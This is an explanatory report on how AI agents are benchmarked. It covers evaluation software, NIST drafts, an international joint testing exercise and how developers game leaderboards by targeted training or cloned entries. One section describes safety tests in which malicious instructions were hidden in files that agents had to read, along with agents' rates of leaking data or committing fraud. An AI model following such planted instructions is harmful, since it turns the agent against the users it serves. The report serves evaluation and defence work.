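Inspect is an open-source evaluation program from the UK's AISI. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of test cases, a solver that attempts them (for an agent, the model with its tools and loop), and a scorer. Inspect sends requests to whichever company hosts the model, runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, and logs every message, tool call and score. The evaluator can test another model by changing one setting.

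Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, uses the container as the common interface instead. Each task is a folder with the instructions, a recipe for building the container, the time and hardware limits, a test script and usually a reference solution. Harbor builds the container, starts the agent inside it and runs the test script, which writes the score to a file. Any agent that can work in the container can take the test, so evaluators can compare finished products such as Claude Code as well as models.

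Either program would save the retailer from writing code to start 600 trials and store the traces. The retailer would still have to write the order database, the four tools, the simulated customer's instructions, the 120 requests with their answers, and the graders. Faults such as the misplaced answer file are in the parts the retailer writes, so adopting a framework would not fix them.

A test written for Inspect doesn't automatically run in Harbor, or vice versa. CUBE, proposed in 2026, would have authors wrap a benchmark once so that any compatible program could run it. It builds on Gym, an older interface in which a program alternates between observing and acting, and on the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Until the main programs support CUBE, it is one more format for benchmark authors to consider.

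### Common records, and a test that three governments ran

Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, defines a shared format for results. Each result is a structured text file that lists the model, the benchmark, the organisation that ran the test, the settings, the metric and the score. A second file can hold the outcome of each task. Converters produce these files from the logs of Inspect and some other programs. Someone still has to add information missing from the logs, such as why the evaluator excluded certain tasks. If a developer never published its token limit, converting its results to the shared format won't reveal it.

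The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports a small 2024 experiment in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. These were question-and-answer tests, so the institutes' setups could not differ in scaffold or environment. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason, yet their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points.

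The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the answer from the model's output in different ways and set different limits on its length. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the 96.4% in the US and 94.8% in the UK. A summary of settings could have shown the different length limits, but the institutes needed the logs to find the difference in extraction, which was in the code and probably would not have appeared in a summary.

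On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The US team let the model reason and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the others kept theirs basic. Better records would help readers understand a gap like this, but to get a single score, the institutes would have had to agree on how much help to give the model.

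### NIST AI 800-2

The most detailed attempt at a common procedure is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI, NIST's AI evaluation centre (since renamed CAISSI), released the draft in January 2026. It is voluntary, covers both language models and agents, and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test them. It has three stages:

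1. *Define the objectives and select benchmarks.* Evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then record whether each benchmark measures that directly or only something related.
2. *Implement and run the evaluation.* They design the protocol, track the results and look for bugs.
3. *Analyse and report the results.* They state the uncertainty, share details and data, and limit their claims to what the test supports.

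NIST AI 800-3 treats the statistics in more depth.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft gives four principles for designing the protocol: comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation (adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do). These principles can conflict, for example when evaluators choose between a common scaffold and each developer's best one.

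According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft's advice on agents covers the scaffold, stopping conditions, and budgets for tokens, time and money. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that the draft singles out internet access as a particularly consequential choice, because the agent might look up the answers.

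Smith also describes the draft's limits. Automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when judgements are subjective, conditions change or people take part. The refund test falls between these cases because a program can verify the payout, but the tone of the conversation is subjective and the customer takes part.

The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy. The draft treats the number of trials per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas they want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. They would also add the robustness and confidence checks described in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. And they want claims to distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that work alone, because 90% accuracy might be enough for an agent that assists but not for one that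 works alone.

The objection is reasonable for a retailer whose agent will work unsupervised. But a universal rule, such as five trials per task, would be wasteful for an evaluator who only wants mean success and could use the extra trials on new tasks. The number of trials should depend on the claim being made, so it is hard to fix in a standard. The Princeton researchers also recommend their own reliability metrics, but the case for repeated trials doesn't depend on adopting them.

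Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. A July guide from an international network of government institutes still linked to the initial draft. NIST has also started on a different approach in its August draft of NIST AI 200-2. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), that draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, including evaluations of agents, instead of using the same tests for everyone. The two drafts are compatible, since an organisation can write its own tasks and still run them by a common procedure. But scores become harder to compare across organisations as each one customises its tests.

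### Formal standards

In February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research into agent security and identity. It focuses mainly on helping agents work safely with other systems, and less on how evaluators should score them.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, applies their existing software-testing standards to AI systems. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text that standards bodies can use as a starting point. The proposed document would help people design suitable tests for particular systems and complement current and future ISO/IEC standards. NIST asked commenters to point out any content that was "not ready for standardization".

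The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and missed their original deadline of April 2025. The subjects, which include risk management, accuracy and robustness, are much broader than agent benchmarks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about evaluations, requiring them to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Evaluators can meet those requirements in many ways, so two compliant evaluations may still be impossible to compare.

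### The joint agent-testing exercise of 2025

The network behind the July guide was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are the EU and nine countries. Its third joint exercise, its largest at the time, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The network first published the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

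One strand tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, some hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read, and some were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as emailing someone when two contacts share a name. All 132 tools in each language were simulated.

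Singapore ran the main trials on Moonshot, a Singaporean program similar to Inspect, so the software was the same for every language. Model A behaved safely on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B on 14% to 35%. With one run of 156 tasks per model and language, each figure has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points. The overall rates of about 40% in English and 37% in Hindi may therefore differ only by chance.

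Even with shared software, the institutes ran into three problems:

- *Judgement.* Annotators disagreed about what counted as harm, for instance whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some annotators always chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a trial as impossible to assess. The French team gives Model A's English pass rate as 60% and the Canadian team gives it as 57%. Leaving out a handful of unassessable trials would be enough to produce that difference.
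- *Translation.* Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to recognise it, so the tool failed.
- *Model graders.* The two grading models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

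In the other strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia used Inspect to run two open models on cybersecurity tasks, 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Rewording the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. This is some evidence that a standard needn't fix every setting. But the confidence intervals were wide, only two models were tested, and agents often worked around a missing tool by running the same commands through another tool.

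Evaluators who use a shared benchmark also inherit its faults. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These problems may have lowered both models' scores, but they may not explain every failure, since agents could still have solved the tasks by other means.

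The exercise also shows why results need a common record. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F was largely unaffected. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap. Most readers will see only the summary. A published results file would let them check which model the temperature affected.

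### What the network has agreed since

In December 2025, members of the network met companies and technical organisations in San Diego. In February 2026, the network published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects much of CAISI's own work.

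The July guide agreed by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice* (2026), is more detailed, but it puts agent evaluations out of scope. It explains that many of its practices apply to them, but refers readers to other documents for scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability. One of these is NIST AI 800-2, a US draft that has not been finalized.

Its most useful distinction for comparing agents is between producing an output and scoring it. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find a model's best performance. Under this rule, the differently prompted SQuAD2.0 results could all be legitimate, as long as nobody presented them as the same measurement.

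The guide also tells evaluators to tune prompts on different tasks from those they use for the final score. It suggests trying ideas on two to five tasks, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

### Why a common pass mark is harder

Demand for pass marks is growing. The Box Commons points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and that many of the people who use them aren't technical. An insurer would find "passed" easier to use than a success rate with a margin of error. Laws on AI audits may add to this demand.

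The joint exercise shows how a single threshold could mislead. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that Model B was less able to follow the malicious instructions in Farsi, not more cautious, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improves. A regulator with one pass mark for "safe behaviour" could approve an agent that passed because it was incompetent, then see its safety get worse after an upgrade.

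The French team found an overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret, because passing means something different in each kind of task. Refusing counts as a pass when the request is harmful and as a failure when it is harmless. A regulator would need a separate threshold for each kind of task.

The harm an error causes also differs between buyers, as it did between the two shops. A common minimum is easier to defend where an error would harm every buyer in much the same way, for instance if the agent gives one customer's address to another.

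### Whether to standardise early

One argument for setting standards early is that evaluation results are hard to compare without them. Three government institutes with expert staff met weekly to coordinate their tests and reconcile results on a simple maths benchmark. A retailer comparing two vendors' scores can't do that, because it won't see either vendor's code and neither vendor has much reason to reveal that its score came from a generous token limit. Common tools also save small evaluators from writing their own. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that a common tool for analysing results helped members exchange expertise efficiently in the network's second joint exercise.

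The main argument against common standards is that they can entrench weak methods. The limit of 2.5 million tokens was ample for the two models in the joint exercise, but Seah and colleagues warn that it may be too low for more capable ones. If the network had made that limit a standard in 2025, evaluators who followed it might now be underestimating newer models. The suggested split between tuning and final tasks could also cause trouble, because it would leave the retailer only 24 to 36 of its 120 requests for the final score, raising the standard error from 2.8 points to between 5.2 and 6.3. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute number of tasks matters more, but a contract that copies the percentages may omit the explanation.

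Standards can also influence what evaluators measure. The network's guide warns that automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score. If every benchmark had to fit one automated interface, authors would have less reason to write tasks that need a person's judgement.

Another objection is that a stable standard lets developers prepare for its format, budget and grading rules. CUBE would make this easier because it is meant for training agents as well as testing them. A developer could connect its training system to every compatible benchmark at once.

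These objections are much stronger against some kinds of standard than others. Adopting a common file format early risks little, because it leaves open which tasks matter and what counts as success. Most of the risk comes from fixing tasks, budgets and pass marks, because these determine who scores well. It therefore makes sense to standardise records now, require evaluators to justify their budgets and number of trials without prescribing either, and leave most pass marks to whoever bears the consequences of mistakes.

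Versioning standards is one way to keep weak methods from becoming permanent. The network's guide suggests numbering evaluations as programmers number software, with a major version for significant design changes, a minor version for additions or adjustments, and a patch for bug fixes. Under this scheme, the retailer's evaluation would go from version 1.2 to 1.3 if it added gift-card requests, and to 2.0 if it doubled the number of turns.

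One weakness of the scheme is that a small code fix can change scores a lot. Fixing the bug that made the CORE-Bench grader reject "96.12", for example, could change a result far more than adding a few tasks would. The retailer should therefore start a new major version whenever a fix noticeably changes scores. It should also set an end date for each old version, or vendors will keep quoting whichever one suits them.

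Minimum disclosure leaves more open, since evaluators may choose their own method as long as they publish it. The 800-2 draft encourages evaluators to consider reporting results for each task as well as the average, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, offers templates that could make such disclosures more uniform. NIST also suggests standardising what agents may and may not do on each benchmark, which would make scores easier to compare and cheating easier to identify.

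A standard that requires disclosure gives developers less of a fixed target to optimize for than one that prescribes a method, but it leaves more work to the reader. An insurer, for example, may not know whether a limit of 50,000 tokens is strict or generous. Published transcripts can reveal the tasks, which spoils a test that depends on keeping them secret. A vendor can also disclose its settings accurately but omit four earlier runs that went badly.

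A buyer can deal with some of this in its purchasing terms. The retailer could consider a vendor's score only if it comes with the full run record, results for each task, the number of runs the vendor made and the reason for any it left out. The retailer could also ask for the complete traces of 20 trials it picks at random. A vendor that wants to keep its tasks secret could show those traces to the retailer's staff without publishing them.

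## How leaderboard rules change what developers do

The retailer can set its own purchasing terms, but it doesn't control public leaderboards, where most readers see only the ranking. A developer that wants to rank higher can improve its model overall, train it for the test, or enter several versions and hope that one scores well by chance. The leaderboard's rules partly determine which of these works.

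### The ranking game

Chen and colleagues study training for the test. They leave out general improvement, so each model's capability is fixed before the game begins. The game has these parts:

- *Capability*, θ, is how good a model is in general. Developers know one another's capabilities, but the evaluator doesn't.
- *Effort*, e, is extra training for this particular test, measured for instance in training steps.
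- *Score*, v(θ, e), is higher for more capable models. Effort raises it too, but by less and less.
- *Reward*, R, depends only on rank, and a lower rank never earns more than a higher one.
- *Cost*, c(e), rises with effort, and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

The evaluator publishes the rules, and all the developers then choose their effort at the same time. Each developer's payoff is:

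payoff = R(rank) − c(e)

Suppose that nobody makes any effort, so the models rank by capability. The developer in place r can gain only by moving up, and its cheapest move is to pass the model directly above. If that takes an effort of d(r), nobody wants to move as long as this holds for every place below first:

c(d(r)) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r)

When the effort needed to pass the next model is at least as great as the value of the higher place, it is a Nash equilibrium for developers to put no effort into the test.

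If the condition fails for even one pair of neighbours, the game has no equilibrium in which each developer settles on a definite amount of effort (a pure-strategy equilibrium). Chen and colleagues first prove that in any such equilibrium, the models rank by capability. The weakest model is therefore last, and its developer can save money by making no effort. The developer one place up can then stop too without falling behind, and so on up to the leader. The only possible equilibrium is therefore zero effort by everyone. But zero effort isn't stable when passing a neighbour costs less than the higher place is worth.

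In the paper's abstract, Chen and colleagues go further and claim to prove that current benchmarks induce games without a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem applies only where the reward for overtaking a competitor exceeds the cost, and they didn't measure either on any real leaderboard. The theorem also doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random. Their plain-language summary on the conference website is closer to the proof, since there they claim only that standard evaluation can create unstable incentives.

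The condition implies that trouble is most likely at the top of the leaderboard if only first place earns a reward, and between tenth and eleventh place if the top ten earn the same reward. Overtaking a competitor also takes little effort when scores are close together, as they are on old benchmarks that most models can solve easily and on new ones that nearly all models fail.

### One decision to overtake

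Consider a leaderboard for refund agents with two developers. A's model is slightly more capable than B's. First place is worth $10,000 more than second, and each step of training for the test costs $10. If A has trained for a steps, B needs this many to pass it:

21 × (1 + a) − 1

The formula comes from a simple version of the score curve that Chen and colleagues use, in which the log-odds of success grow with the logarithm of 1 + e.

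If A does no training, B can take first place with 20 steps. That costs $200 and earns $10,000, so B trains. A can prevent this by training for 47 steps, which costs $470. B would then need 1,007 steps, at a cost of $10,070, and would do better not to train. But if B doesn't train, A doesn't need the protection and would rather save the $470. Then 20 steps would again be enough for B to take first place.

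Whatever the two developers choose, at least one would want to change its choice. Real developers can't take back money they have already spent, and they submit new versions over months. A real contest would therefore probably look like a series of small, test-specific updates, which bring little benefit to the customers who use the agents.

### Training every model before the test

Under tune-before-test, the evaluator gives every submitted model the same amount of task-specific training before scoring it. If A and B each get 49 steps, B now needs 21 × 50 − 1, or 1,049 steps in total to pass A, and its developer would have to pay for the other 1,000. That would cost $10,000, exactly what the higher place is worth, so the developer has nothing to gain. The evaluator spends $490 per model and doesn't have to find out which developers had already trained their models for the task.

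The common training works because the first steps raise a model's score the most. They teach it things like the format of the test, which both models have learned after 49 steps. Each further gain in score takes more steps than the last, so B now needs 1,000 steps to close a lead it could once have closed with 20.

Diminishing returns alone aren't enough. If 20 steps made up for B's lower capability at every score, B would still need only 20 extra steps after the common training. Chen and colleagues therefore also assume that catching up never gets easier for the weaker model as the target score rises. For tune-before-test to change a developer's decision, catching up has to get harder by enough to outweigh the reward.

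### The Qwen2.5 experiment

To check these assumptions, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine language benchmarks. They used model size as a proxy for capability. Each model trained for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off.

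The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results and calculated the smallest number of extra training steps that would let any model overtake the one ranked just above it. That number was 18 without common training and 384,668 after 3,000 steps of common training.

Both figures come from the fitted curves. The second describes training more than 100 times longer than any run in the experiment, so a slightly different curve could give a very different number. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. After 500 common steps, for instance, the curves already imply that the 7-billion model would need 5,890 more steps to match the 14-billion model.

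The experiment also used models from one family that differ a good deal in size. On HellaSwag, another of the nine benchmarks, no amount of continued training would let a smaller model catch a larger one, so its developer would have no reason to try. Chen and colleagues expect rivals on real leaderboards to be closer in capability. Developers would then be more tempted to practice, and the evaluator might need more common training to discourage them.

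The number of common steps needed to stabilise a ranking depends on the reward for a higher place. In one rough calculation, Chen and colleagues suppose that a higher place is worth 1,000 steps of effort, and find that about 4 common steps would be enough. But the calculation assumes that the weaker model needs 13.7 steps to catch up, although the minimum they report for any pair is 18. The result is therefore best read as evidence that surprisingly few common steps are needed, not as a precise estimate.

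The choice of training data can also affect a model's score considerably. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. An evaluator could unintentionally favour one developer by picking data that suits that developer's model.

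Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs no training set. The model first practises on a single example with a known answer. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the first example changed the results by less than 1%. That comparison somewhat favours the new method, since replacing one example is a smaller change than replacing a whole dataset. To test whether the models had merely adapted to the questions they practised on, the researchers also trained them on half of MATH500 and scored them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves.

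They then applied this training to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to variants that other groups had trained further for reasoning. The variants' published scores were 27% higher on average than the original model's, but the gap almost disappeared after all the models received the same training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, was one variant that kept an advantage. Much of the reported progress may therefore have come from familiarity with this kind of problem. The 27% difference is still real for a buyer who will use a model without training it further. Tune-before-test measures what a model could do after training, so a retailer that doesn't plan to train its agent also needs the score from before training.

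### An equivalent for agents

None of the nine benchmarks in the Qwen2.5 experiment tests agents, and applying tune-before-test to agents raises several difficulties.

The most practical obstacle is that many developers don't let outsiders retrain their best models, and Wang and Heckel's method also requires changing the model. A developer could carry out the common training for the evaluator, but the evaluator would then have to supervise the training or trust the developer.

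Developers can also adapt the scaffold. Two changes to how OpenAI's scaffold handled a long history nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, without any training. Giving every model the same fine-tuning wouldn't cancel an advantage like that. The gain also came in one jump, whereas the theory assumes that scores rise smoothly and ever more slowly. If a weaker agent can overtake a stronger one with one clever tool, shared fine-tuning may not make overtaking difficult.

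Ranking agents is also difficult because they have more than one capability. Suppose agent A applies the refund policy correctly 90% of the time and handles conversations well 70% of the time, while agent B's rates are 80% and 90%. If policy counts for 70% of the score, A leads 84 to 83. If the two count equally, B leads 85 to 80. Chen and colleagues weight capabilities in this way, so "ranking by capability" depends on the weights the evaluator chose. Evaluators can't use tune-before-test to determine whether those weights are right.

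In an equivalent for refund agents, the evaluator might give every entrant the same 60 practice requests, with a working environment and graders. Each agent would get the same number of practice trials and the same budget, which its developer could use to revise prompts, tools and stored notes. Developers could also retrain their models, but only if every entrant were able to do so. The evaluator would then freeze each agent, score it on different requests, and publish the scores from before and after practice.

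Before relying on such a rule, the evaluator would need evidence that it affects agents as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts. It could test several agents after 0, 20, 60 and 180 practice trials to see whether returns to practice diminish and whether weaker agents find it harder to catch up at higher scores. It should also repeat the test with another set of practice requests, because a change in the ranking would show that the result depends on the choice of practice material.

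Even a successful version would only make practice less worthwhile. The game holds capability fixed, so it can't show whether developers would use what they save to build better agents.

### Entering many versions

A model's actual score depends partly on luck, and a developer can exploit this by entering more than once. Chen and colleagues leave out this luck by treating the score as a fixed number or as the model's average over many tests.

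*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It combined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The organisers had allowed some developers to test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions in one month.

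Some of those versions were presumably better than others, and choosing a better one is ordinary development. But the winner's curse also inflates the highest score. If a developer entered identical copies of one agent in the retailer's test, trial noise alone would make its best score too high by these amounts on average:

| Copies entered | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
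| 3 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points |
| 27 | 2.3 points |

Private testing also shows developers what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased this data's share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Extra entries can therefore help a developer train for the leaderboard's prompts, as well as giving it more chances to score well by luck.

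Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that one of its models appeared too rarely. They disclose this, and their count of private versions doesn't depend on their opinion of the rules. The study covers chatbots, but picking the best of several noisy scores has the same statistical effect for agents.

### A ranking that gives copies no advantage

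Hiding the bad scores isn't necessary for extra entries to pay. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study a leaderboard on which every entry is public but developers can submit clones, meaning identical or nearly identical copies of a model. They assume that voters behave exactly as the leaderboard's statistics require. If model i has quality Q(i), it beats model j with probability:

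exp(Q(i)) / (exp(Q(i)) + exp(Q(j)))

The leaderboard estimates each model's Q from the votes. A clone gets its own votes, so it gives the developer another chance to rank highly. It also changes the competition for every other model, which can help or hurt the developer, but this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, adding another clone benefits the developer whenever a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first on a ranking the developer cares about.

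A developer can gain a lot by entering copies of the same model. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. In simulations that treated the published scores from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in January 2026 as the models' true quality, some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. Models gained most when their scores were close to those of several rivals and each pair of models had few votes.

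Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models, and the leaderboard then lowers any model's score that is higher than the score of a model its developer placed above it:

corrected score = lowest estimated score among the model itself and all those its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer enters two copies of an agent and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 78% and copy 2 scores 82%, the leaderboard lowers copy 2 to 78%. If copy 1 scores 82% and copy 2 scores 78%, neither score changes. Either way, the developer's best score is copy 1's score, so the second copy gives the developer no extra chance at a high score. This holds even if the evaluator doesn't know that the two agents are copies.

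On Arena the protection is only approximate, because a clone still slightly changes the other models' scores. If developers rank their own models correctly, the correction also can't increase the largest error in any score. But a developer may not know which of its models is better, or may have a reason to misreport. For example, its closed model might be slightly better than its open one but have no chance of winning overall, while the open one could top the ranking of open models. Ranking the closed model first could lower the open one's score through bad luck, so the developer ranks the open one first.

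Hays and colleagues propose two variants to address these problems. One ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models. The other applies the correction within each ranking separately, so a closed model can't affect the ranking of open ones.

All of this depends on the evaluator knowing which entries belong to the same developer. A developer that enters copies through a subsidiary or partner would regain its extra chances at a lucky high score. The rule also covers only the entries that the evaluator sees. If the refund tasks are public, a developer can test 27 versions privately and submit the one that did best.

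### Limits, pre-registration and publication

Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time. A leaderboard could also use pre-registration, where the developer names the version that will count before anyone sees its result. The self-ranking in You-Rank-We-Rank is similar because the developer has to commit to a favourite in advance.

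These rules would have different effects on the developer with 27 identical refund agents:

| Rule | Excess in its best counted score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.3 points | Readers can't tell how many versions it tried |
| At most three entries in total | 1.0 points | Also restricts a developer with many different agents |
| At most three entries at a time | Up to 2.3 points | It can test all 27 in nine rounds |
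| Publish every score | 2.3 points | Readers have to make the correction themselves |
| Name one version in advance | None | It may name the wrong version if its agents really differ |

Compulsory publication still has some value, because a reader who sees 27 similar scores has reason to doubt the top one. But it can discourage developers from testing unfinished models and may reveal products they haven't announced. A limit is easy to enforce and shares the evaluator's time fairly, but by itself it only reduces the problem.

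Pre-registration addresses the selection most directly, and allowing private tests first would reduce its main weakness. The developer could try several versions, choose one, and have the evaluator score it in new trials. As Hays and colleagues point out, lucky results in private tests then give no advantage, provided that the earlier data don't count towards the ranking. The evaluator should give every developer the same number of private tests and use different tasks from those in the ranked trials, so that no one gains an advantage from practice. It can also publish the number of versions each developer tried, but not their scores. For a small leaderboard of refund agents, this combination is probably better than any single rule.

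### Averages and win rates

Many benchmarks combine several datasets into one ranking, and the method of combining them affects how much targeted training a developer needs to raise an agent's rank. Suppose a leaderboard ranks ten agents by their average score on five sets of refund tasks. The leader scores 68% on each set. Another agent ranks fifth on every set, with scores of 50%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 65%, which average 60%. If its developer trains it to score 100% on the first set, its average rises to 70% and it takes first place.

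Under mean win rate, an agent's score on each set is the share of the ten agents, including itself, that it equals or beats. The fifth-placed agent starts with 0.6 on each set and the leader with 1, a total gap of 2 across the five sets. Training the fifth-placed agent on one set raises its score there to 1 and lowers the leader's to 0.9, which closes the gap by 0.5. Its developer now has to train on four of the five sets to draw level.

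*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* makes this calculation for real leaderboards. For each model, it finds the smallest number of datasets its developer would have to train on to reach the top. These are the medians:

| Method of combining | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of pairwise comparisons | 29 | 12 |
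| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The study assumes that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and doesn't change scores on other datasets, which makes manipulation look easier than it is. The medians also describe typical models, and models near the top need to train on fewer datasets. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for 14% of the models if they are ranked by average score and 5% if they are ranked by mean win rate, a difference of about two models out of 22.

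A drawback of mean win rate is that an agent's result depends on which other agents enter. A developer could change the gaps between its rivals by adding weak agents or copies. HELM, a large public evaluation project, used mean win rate at first but chose the average score for a newer leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. An evaluator that uses win rates therefore needs rules on who may enter and how often.

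### Closer competitors and the size of the reward

Developers may be increasingly tempted to overtake rivals, because the leading models' scores are getting closer together. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled, so the narrowing wasn't only due to developers releasing more versions. In the ranking game, a smaller gap in scores usually makes overtaking easier, so the condition for a stable ranking becomes harder to meet unless the rewards for neighbouring places have also moved closer together.

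Developers' models still have different strengths. Raman and colleagues compared how each developer's best model performed in each category with what the model's overall strength and the category's difficulty would predict. Some differences lasted, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing. Developers also tended to improve more in categories where they were further behind. Each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement at the developer's next release. These are correlations, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused them.

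Their theory also differs from the ranking game because developers care about how often they beat their rivals, so a slightly better model earns a slightly higher reward, with no jump when it passes a competitor. A stable outcome then exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough. Data from OpenRouter suggest that real rewards lie between the two theories. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the text OpenRouter processed, so customers don't all go to whichever model is first. But OpenRouter carries only part of the market, and its customers also choose by price and speed.

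Qiu and colleagues conclude that larger prizes for the top places can reduce gaming in contests between people. In their model, steeper rewards draw out more creative effort, so contestants rely less on routine work that merely raises the score. This is compatible with the result from the ranking game, because developers in that game can only practise for the test, while Qiu's contestants can also do better work. Whether a larger prize helps or harms depends on whether it mainly encourages real improvement or practice.

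Buyers, not the evaluator, usually decide what a top rank is worth. If retailers always hire the top-ranked refund agent, a half-point lead can be worth an entire contract. If they shortlist every agent whose score is statistically tied with the leader's and then test those agents on their own requests, passing the leader earns nothing extra. The jump in reward then moves to the edge of the shortlist, where developers whose agents just miss the cut have a strong reason to practise for the test.

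## Keeping tasks secret and replacing them

A developer can practise for a test only if it can predict what the test will contain. It may know the answers to particular tasks, because they were in its training data or because its agent can look them up during a trial. Or it may know only which kinds of task to expect, and train for those at the expense of everything else. For example, if every developer knows that the refund test contains no gift-card requests, none of them has a reason to teach its agent about gift cards, even if they haven't seen any of the 120 requests.

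Keeping the test's requests and answers secret stops a developer from training on them, and replacing them regularly makes old answers useless. But a developer who can tell which kinds of request the test contains can still train only for those kinds. To discourage that, the evaluator has to leave developers unsure what the test will contain, or add the kinds it is missing.

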